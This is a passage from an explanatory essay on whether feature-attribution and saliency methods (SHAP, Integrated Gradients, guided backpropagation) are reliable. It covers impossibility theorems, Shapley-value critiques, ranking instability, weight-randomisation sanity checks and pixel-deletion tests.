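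The most useful defence of these methods is that locating the evidence can expose a bad reason for a prediction, even if it can't establish that the model's reasons are good. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* says saliency maps are better suited to finding incorrect areas of focus than to explaining a model. It describes a review of models that detected covid-19 in chest X-rays. The maps showed that many of the models used parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are more seriously ill, so the marker can help predict a bad outcome without any sign of disease in the lungs. That is enough reason for a doctor not to rely on such a model, even without knowing how it processes the marker.

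If a saliency map highlights the marker on an X-ray, we have good reason to distrust the network. But a map that highlights the lungs rules out one kind of mistake at most, because the network could be recognising pneumonia or responding to the brightness of the exposure in that part of the image.

Rudin concedes that saliency maps can help to determine which part of an image a classifier leaves out, but even that may be too optimistic, because a region can matter and still get a low score, like a dog's black nose or either of its ears. If a network could use either a marker in one corner of an image or a hospital's logo in another, an occlusion map might show zeros in both places, because covering one leaves the other visible. To find out whether the network relies on them, a developer would have to remove both at once and see whether the prediction changes.

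## What has been proved about inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even when SHAP or Integrated Gradients values are exact, a score of zero does not guarantee that the network ignores the feature, nor does a positive score guarantee that raising the feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers made the first of these inferences, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

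### The developer's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose that a hospital's marker covers one pixel of an X-ray, and a developer wants to know whether the network responds to moderate changes in that pixel's brightness. Her two hypotheses are that the output stays the same throughout a certain range of brightness and that it changes by at least a certain amount. She must choose between them using only the attributions for this one image, but she can use any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

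Two probabilities measure how good her rule is. Specificity is the probability that she clears a network that ignores the pixel, and sensitivity is the probability that she catches a network that responds to it. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the network of each kind on which her rule performs worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If her rule has a specificity of 90 per cent, its sensitivity is therefore at most 10 per cent. She could do equally well by ignoring the attributions and flagging one network in ten at random. The same bound applies to telling whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the output, or to distinguishing any other two kinds of behaviour within the range. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, which researchers call a question of recourse.

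The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal sampling have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling but have not proved one.

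The proofs rely on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is already nearly black. The second is that, for each behaviour in question, the class of possible models includes some that behave this way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and a large enough one can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

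### How different models get the same attribution

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. Completeness then leaves a method no choice, because the only attribution must equal the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a black baseline of 0, and suppose the developer asks about the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Here are three models:

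| Output as brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Attribution if black gives −0.5 | Attribution if black gives 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first model's output rises in a straight line from −0.5 for black to 0.4 at brightness 0.4, then to 0.6 at brightness 0.6. The second model's output also starts at −0.5, but rises to 0.6 at brightness 0.4 and then falls. The third model's output rises from −0.5 to 0.5 at brightness 0.4 and stays there. The attribution is 1 for all three. If the output for black were 0.5 instead, with the outputs between brightness 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged, all three attributions would be 0.

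A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the feature raises the output, which could also fall or stay the same. An attribution of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature. We could obtain any other attribution by moving the left end of the line. If the baseline is a data set instead of one black image, the attribution is the output minus the average output over that data set, and we can adjust the slope outside the range until the average gives the attribution we want.

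With many features, the model can be a sum of one such function per feature. Because attributions are linear, each feature then gets the attribution of its own function, so the construction works for all of them.

The proof of the bound uses two networks built to have identical attributions, although one ignores the pixel and the other responds to it. The developer's rule uses only the attributions, so it flags both networks with the same probability r. Her specificity is at most 1 − r, because that is the probability that she clears the network that ignores the pixel. Her sensitivity is at most r, because that is the probability that she flags the other network. Her specificity is therefore at most 1 minus her sensitivity.

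Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any short summary of a network will be the same for some different networks. The theorem is the stronger result that, for any local difference the user wants to detect, there are networks that differ in exactly this respect and still have the same attributions.

### Why the plain gradient can do better

For the three models in the table, the gradients at brightness 0.5 are 1, −1 and 0, which are the correct answers to the developer's question. For any one network that has a gradient at the image, the gradient predicts the effect of a change as accurately as we like, provided the change is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the change is, because they still depend on the output at a distant baseline.

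The gradient predicts the effect of a small enough change in brightness, but how small depends on the network. The formal statement in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* requires one distance that works for every model in the class, which is too strong unless something limits how quickly slopes can change. For any distance we choose, a network's output could be flat at the current brightness and start to climb halfway across that distance. Its gradient would be zero, the same as for a network whose output stays flat.

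### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. As a first step towards finding out, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the theorem to apply, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and a half of these models. When a = 1, n = 2 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, for example, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so someone who lowered x slightly in response to its negative attribution, hoping to raise the output, would lower it further.

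They then trained neural networks on five data sets of tables, including credit approvals and the chemistry of wines, and three of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories). For each data set, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, varying one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs.

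For recourse, the question was whether the output was higher on average when the feature was raised than when it was lowered. The user's rule was to answer yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. The other question, which matters to a developer looking for a shortcut, was whether the output was sensitive to the feature. A feature counted as sensitive if changing it made the output vary more than changing 80 per cent of comparable features did, and the rule was to answer yes if the attribution's absolute value exceeded a threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate (an ROC curve). Guessing produces points along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

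SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero, but both were often close to guessing. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing and sometimes no better. On the images, all five methods were close to guessing.

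The image results are hard to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers tested only ten pixels per image to save time. Changing one pixel usually has little effect on a classifier, and a developer looking for a watermark would not change its pixels one at a time. The SHAP software hid whole groups of pixels to approximate its values, so it was measuring something different from the effect of one pixel. The plain gradient should have succeeded if the changes had been small enough, so its poor results suggest that 10 per cent was too much, or that the outputs moved too little to measure clearly. Results were similar for changes between 1 and 50 per cent, and with even smaller changes the recorded output sometimes didn't move at all. The experiments give good reason not to read the sign or size of a single pixel's score as a prediction about that pixel, but they are much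 less informative about whether a bright region in a heatmap marks a region that matters.

### Asking the network directly

If the question is what happens when a feature changes, the obvious method is to change it and run the network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works, provided that the output can't change faster than some maximum slope L. The developer tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and flags the network if the output changes. She never flags a network that ignores the feature, so her specificity is 1. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere, her sensitivity is

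1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

An output with a limited slope can't jump to a new value and back at a single point, so the change extends over a range of values that random trials eventually hit. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, eleven trials give a sensitivity of 91 per cent. Limiting the slope doesn't help attributions in the same way, because the models used to prove the impossibility theorem can also satisfy that limit.

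The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Suppose a developer wants to detect whether changing the pixels of a ten-pixel watermark by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that she would need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. That is feasible for one watermark but hardly for every region of every image. If she already suspects the watermark, she can often do better by painting over it and running the network once, although this tests only that change. The attributions could still help her decide where to look first.

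### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives worst-case figures for specificity and sensitivity, so it doesn't imply that attributions from a typical trained network are random. Nobody trains a network to have the misleading shape used in the proof. But a user who relies on the attributions has to assume that her network doesn't have such a shape, and she can't confirm this from the attributions.

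Extra knowledge can make the second assumption fail. Suppose we know that the output either never falls or never rises as income increases, whatever the other features are. We can then work out which is true from the sign of the Integrated Gradients attribution and whether the income is above or below its baseline, unless the attribution is zero. The assumption fails for linear models for a similar reason. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) makes the general complaint that guarantees for explanation methods tend to hold in simple cases, where people have little need for an explanation.

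A nearby baseline violates the first assumption. With a baseline of 0.45 instead of black, the three models in the table get attributions of 0.05, −0.05 and 0, which distinguish them. This supports Merrick and Taly's advice to choose reference inputs to suit the question, although attribution with a nearby baseline is hardly different from a direct test.

Defenders can also point out that completeness was designed for comparing an input with a baseline. An attribution of 1 in the table correctly means that the output is 1 higher than for a black pixel, but it doesn't predict how the output would change if the pixel were slightly brighter. This defence seems sound, but it means that people can't learn much of what they hoped to from attributions, including whether a loan applicant should raise or lower her income.

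The theorem does not cover methods without completeness, such as occlusion and learned masks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite learned masks among the methods that have outperformed SHAP and Integrated Gradients in many tests, but note that it is still unclear mathematically when such methods are reliable.

### An alarm that stays silent

A second group of results uses logic to decide which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction. If the features in such a set keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. They consider only minimal sets, which lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. Irrelevant features are never needed to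 keep the prediction or to change it.

One of their classifiers has four features that are each 0 or 1. It works like an alarm with a power switch and three doors, which sounds if the power is on and exactly one door is open. When the power is on and all three doors are closed, the alarm is silent. The three closed doors guarantee this, and no smaller set of features does. The power is irrelevant because it makes no difference when all the doors are closed.

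For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 combinations of features as equally likely and define v as the share of the remaining combinations in which the alarm sounds. The contribution of the power switch depends on how many doors we already know to be closed:

| Doors known to be closed | v, power unknown | v, power known to be on | Power adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
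| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The power is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in a random order of the four features, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four Shapley values must add up to the output minus its average, 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each door. The power therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, although it is the only irrelevant feature.

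A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. In another of their examples, the output copies feature 1 if feature 3 is 0, and feature 2 if feature 3 is 1. When all three are 1, features 2 and 3 together guarantee the output, so feature 3 is relevant. Its Shapley value is still 0, because adding feature 3 lowers v by 1/4 when only feature 1 is known and raises v by 1/4 when only feature 2 is known.

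Huang and Marques-Silva prove that classifiers with an irrelevant feature at the top exist for any number of features from four upwards. To see how common they are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, went through all 65,534 classifiers with four such features, leaving out the two whose output never changes:

| Failure for at least one input | Share of classifiers |
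|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a Shapley value other than zero | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% |

These percentages count a classifier if the failure occurs for any of its 16 inputs. The rates are much lower when counted by input. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10 per cent of the roughly one million cases, and outranks all others in 0.16 per cent. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that training would be unlikely to produce, so we can't assume the rates apply to trained networks.

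### Replies from defenders of SHAP

Lundberg and Lee don't appear to have published a reply to these papers. The most important objection, which the critics themselves report in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), is that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things. They answer that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, and that they can't see what the values could mean that wouldn't mislead people. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

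The dispute is about what "influence" means. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. The power switch does add something when the state of some doors is unknown, but it has no influence once we know that all the doors are closed. The alarm example doesn't contradict the axiom, so "refutation" is too strong if it means that the mathematics fails. But a technician who asked why the alarm was silent and got a list with the power switch at the top would probably check the wrong thing.

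Defenders might add that she can already see this from the signs, since the doors' negative values count against the alarm and the power's positive value counts in favour of it. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the power plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or in making it sound. They also found that in 11.65 per cent of the four-feature classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

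A better defence is to compare this alarm only with others that have their power on. The power switch then adds nothing to any coalition and gets 0, and each door gets −1/8, so the Shapley values agree with the logic. Someone has to know that the power should stay fixed, but the result suggests that the choice of value function contributes to the problem. Marques-Silva and Huang themselves suspect that the calculation includes some sets of features that it should leave out.

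*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends SHAP and similar methods more generally. It accepts many criticisms as guidance for future research, but objects to the "explainability perfectionism" of rejecting a method because nobody has perfectly defined what it should measure. This is a reasonable argument for using SHAP to generate hypotheses, but a weaker one for using it in decisions where nobody will check the feature ranking.

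NeurIPS, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's critique in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Marques-Silva hasn't given up on attribution scores altogether, since his 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* is subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP".

### Why exact values are rarely available

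The examples are tiny because exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva cite research that found exact computation intractable in general, although efficient methods exist for some classes of models, including certain logical circuits. The number of subsets alone doesn't prove intractability, because a method may not need to go through them all, as with linear models under marginal sampling.

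If we have a table of the model's output for every possible input, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the table. But the table doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature, so 30 features require more than a billion rows.

Marques-Silva and Huang report that exact Shapley values had little or no correlation with the SHAP software's output in their experiments. Some of the disagreement could come from approximation error and some from different value functions, since the exact values treat all inputs as equally likely, while the software usually relies on a sample of data.

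### Rankings of correlated features

A third result concerns what happens to a ranking when developers train the same model again. It comes from a preprint of May 2026 by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They rank features by their importance to a model as a whole, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a data set, and ask for three properties:

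- Faithful: if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the output.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features j and k, j is more important in one possible model and k is more important in another. The proof is that a complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires k to come first.

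The conclusion follows almost immediately from these definitions, since one fixed list can't match two models with different rankings. It holds for any measure of importance, not just Shapley values. It doesn't establish how often retraining reverses the order, but Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, so a lender's main stated reason for refusing a loan could depend on the random seed used in training.

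Their more detailed predictions are less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the basic theory predicts that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 will be used 5.26 times as much as the other. In their experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, and they advise readers to treat such formulas as rough estimates. A computer has checked their proofs, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The preprint also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

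Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, so that interchangeable features come out nearly tied instead of in an arbitrary order. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what models of this type tend to learn from the data. It helps less with a single network already in use, because that network may rely on income and hardly at all on the debt ratio, and the average would hide this. Neighbouring pixels in an image are usually strongly correlated, so retrained networks may well rank them differently. That matters little if the same region stays bright in the heatmap, but it is another reason not to read much into the scores of individual pixels.

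## Tests that randomise the model and check whether the map changes

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and his colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Neither test requires knowing the correct map, and anyone who has the weights can run the first, which randomises them. Researchers now routinely run that test on new methods, although they disagree about what the results mean.

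### The two tests

In the first test, the researchers use a trained network to compute the map for a picture. They then replace the weights of the last layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again for the same picture and class. Next they randomise the layer below as well, and continue downwards until no trained weights remain. At each step they measure how similar the new map is to the original. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

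For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures. A picture of a shirt might now have the label "sandal", so a network could only memorise which label belonged to which picture. They trained each network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, although it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

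"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used three measures of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The paper calculated it both with and without the signs of the attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average, their variation and how closely they vary together. The third measure is the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. As a check, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure was close to zero.

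The tests mainly used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomised. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive numbers back through each ReLU, gave maps that hardly changed as the upper layers were randomised, and so did its product with Grad-CAM. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map with all weights randomised was virtually indistinguishable from the trained network's map. Maps from Integrated Gradients and from gradient times input also kept the outline of the object.

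The reviewers of the draft asked whether the code for guided backpropagation was correct. Adebayo and colleagues later reran the guided backpropagation experiments because of a bug and reported that the conclusions stayed the same.

One reviewer doubted the logic of the shuffled-label test. The features that help a network classify a picture might also help it memorise the picture, so a correct map could look similar in both cases. This objection seems fair to me, and it makes the test harder to interpret than the one that randomises the weights, because a network with random weights hasn't memorised anything.

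Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who see an object's edges highlighted may think this confirms that the network recognised the object. A reviewer replied that we should expect some resemblance because networks process edges too.

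### Why an untrained network can still draw the object

Part of the reason is the architecture. For example, a row of six pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and an untrained network adds up the outputs of one ReLU for each pair of neighbours. Each ReLU receives 2 times the left pixel minus 3 times the right one, where 2 and −3 are random weights. This input is −1 in the bright half and 0 in the dark half, so those ReLUs output 0. Only the ReLU across the edge receives a positive input, 2. The gradient is therefore 2 for the third pixel, −3 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, which marks the edge exactly even though the network has had no training.

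Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a single convolutional layer. Wherever the brightness is uniform, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient can't vary there. They suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks. But a reviewer pointed out that a single convolutional layer is little more than an edge detector, so a map of the edges is correct. The argument is also incomplete, because the plain gradient did change in the deep network.

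The other reason is that some methods multiply by the input. Suppose a white stroke covers the last two of four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | −2 | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

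Both products are zero outside the stroke, whatever the gradients are. Their rank correlation is −0.78, but if we ignore the signs it becomes 0.78, and the method seems to fail the test. Sundararajan and Taly found the same problem in the original experiments. Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023).

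A reviewer of the original paper thought the underlying fault was that these methods treat zero as a special value. This is the same problem as the black baseline, and the randomisation test detects it only indirectly.

It isn't hard to design a method that passes these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the categories compete for each pixel. For a photograph of a bird, the unmodified method's map still showed the bird whichever layer the researchers randomised, while the modified method's map went almost blank.

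### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so even a network with random weights may respond to the digit. A correct map of the trained network will highlight the digit too. The maps of the two networks then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could also affect tests on ImageNet, where the object is often alone in the centre of the photograph.

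They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the picture from an untrained one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and a second to identify the digit, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy on new pictures. In a task with photographs, they placed two side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the espresso's group of categories. The network trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

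Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the trained network's maps highlighted the object that determined the label, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both objects. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation can't depend on what a network has learned. It is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph. If the only object is in the centre, a correct map and a map unaffected by training may look the same, so neither the test nor a developer looking at the map could tell them apart.

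Results also vary between networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested a smoothed version of guided backpropagation on several object-detection networks and reported that the method failed on one of them.

### Noise and surviving layers

Guided backpropagation had done badly in tests that randomised the network. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation found the influential regions much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. They averaged these results over 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each of three networks. They give two explanations for the contradiction between the two kinds of test.

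The first is that the test rewards noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ²(A) + σ²(B) + C)

where σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ(AB) is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and with variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009 the result is about 0.009. A method that ignored the network and coloured the pixels at random would therefore get an almost perfect score. We could expose that method by running it twice on the same network, but the plain gradient is harder to catch. It gives the same map every time, even though in deep ReLU networks its values fluctuate from pixel to pixel much like noise. Its good score may thus be partly due to its speckles.

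Their other explanation is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a correct map gives that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues five times randomised VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upwards. In the relevance maps, the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible each time, while a lake and the grass stayed blank.

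Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into the same unit, and activations in one group are at least ten times as large as in the other. According to their theorem, if random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total exceeds it in at most about 3 per cent of cases. A correct map of the randomised network should therefore still highlight much of what the original map did.

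Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they advise checking only whether the map changes, not ranking methods by how much it changes. I find this convincing for the steps in which part of the network is still trained. It doesn't apply to the X-ray maps, because no trained weights were left in that comparison.

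### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture before comparing them. They also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remained. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, as Binder's argument predicts, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. But the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

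The other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy,

ξ = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the whole network becomes random. If 90 per cent of the pixels fall into one of two bins at first and 50 per cent afterwards, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, or by 113 per cent. The idea is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be less orderly.

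With this version, guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in the ranking. No method was consistently best, and in some settings a purely random map did not rank last. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the question is only whether the map depends on the weights. However, the entropy does not depend on where the values are, so a map that moved from the dog to the lawn without changing its mix of values would score zero.

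They also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 comparisons, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original, once by only 0.001. The highest reliability score was 0.74 out of 1.

There is still no agreed procedure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists randomising the whole network, single layers, or all layers in either direction. The choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome:

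- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. For one new method, the rank correlation between the maps was about 1.00, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.
- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer. By one measure, the cosine, its built-in map had a similarity of 0.963 to the original. The top tenth of its patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance alone would give 0.10.
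- *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and reports results only for the fully randomised network.

The result also depends on how much of the network is randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 pictures to test a network that detects crop diseases. Randomising only the classifier on top gave a rank correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, and the paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. Randomising the whole network gave 0.18 and 0.26. If Binder and colleagues are right about the lower layers, the second pair is the fairer comparison, and it shows a much smaller difference between the two methods.

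### Changes that should leave the map alone

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a white pixel has a weight of 2, for example, its contribution falls from 2 to 0, and the constant rises by 2. The two networks have identical weights, gradients and predictions.

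The maps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and Integrated Gradients with the darkest value as its baseline stayed the same. The maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. SmoothGrad gave the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

The failures occur because zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so a method that treats zero as "absent" compares the digit with a black picture in one and a white picture in the other. Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both networks if the user shifts the baseline along with the picture. The test therefore shows the risk of using the default baseline without checking how the software encodes pixels, more than it proves the calculation wrong. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard to every picture, again with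 matching constants, and it appeared in the maps with every Integrated Gradients baseline they had tried. More generally, people can deliberately alter saliency maps without changing the network's predictions.

Retraining is a less artificial change. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a ResNet that differed only in their random starting weights and other random choices during training. Each copy labelled between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent of the test photographs correctly. For each photograph, they averaged the 30 gradient maps and divided the overall size of the average by that of the deviations from it. This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the differences between networks were about 70 per cent larger than what the networks had in common. For one photograph of a golf ball, the areas that individual networks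 highlighted hardly overlapped with the average map.

A different training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so other random choices during training also contribute to the variation. The variation affected SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, although it affected Grad-CAM at the top layer less. Averaging over tens of networks removes most of it.

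Like the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues describe, this variation is mainly a problem for people who use a network to learn about the world, such as researchers who study tumours with a network trained on tissue samples. The variation may reflect real differences between networks, but the maps alone don't show how much of it does.

If the gradient maps of two well-trained networks differ this much, a large difference between the maps of a trained and a random network is weak evidence that the trained network's map shows what it learned. A better control would also measure how much the maps of two trained networks differ, and check whether the random network's map differs from a trained network's by more than that.

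### What a pass shows

A low similarity after randomisation doesn't show that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", though *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes it as a sign that they are. If a method passes the test, so does a version that reverses the order of the pixels in every map, because the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps stays the same. The reversed version passes even though it ranks the most important pixel last and the least important first.

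Passing these tests shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026), which applied them to a weather model, adds that passing doesn't establish scientific validity. Calling them necessary also needs some qualification, since Yona and Greenfeld's digits show that a correct map can stay the same when the model is randomised. But if a developer randomises her whole network and the map still looks the same, she can't use that map to find out what the network learned in training, even if the map is right.

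## Tests that score attributions by removing pixels or planting a known answer

A map that ranks the most important pixel last can pass the randomisation tests, but it should do badly if researchers remove pixels in ranked order and track the class's probability. Many researchers use this as their main test of faithfulness. Others build a data set in which the network has to rely on a feature they chose, then check whether the map highlights it.

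### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests in *RISE*. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the class as they are removed. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better. For a picture with four patches, a good ranking might bring the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.21. A bad ranking might bring it from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.61. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

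A saliency map that correctly highlights the background loses points when it is compared with a box drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test without this penalty.

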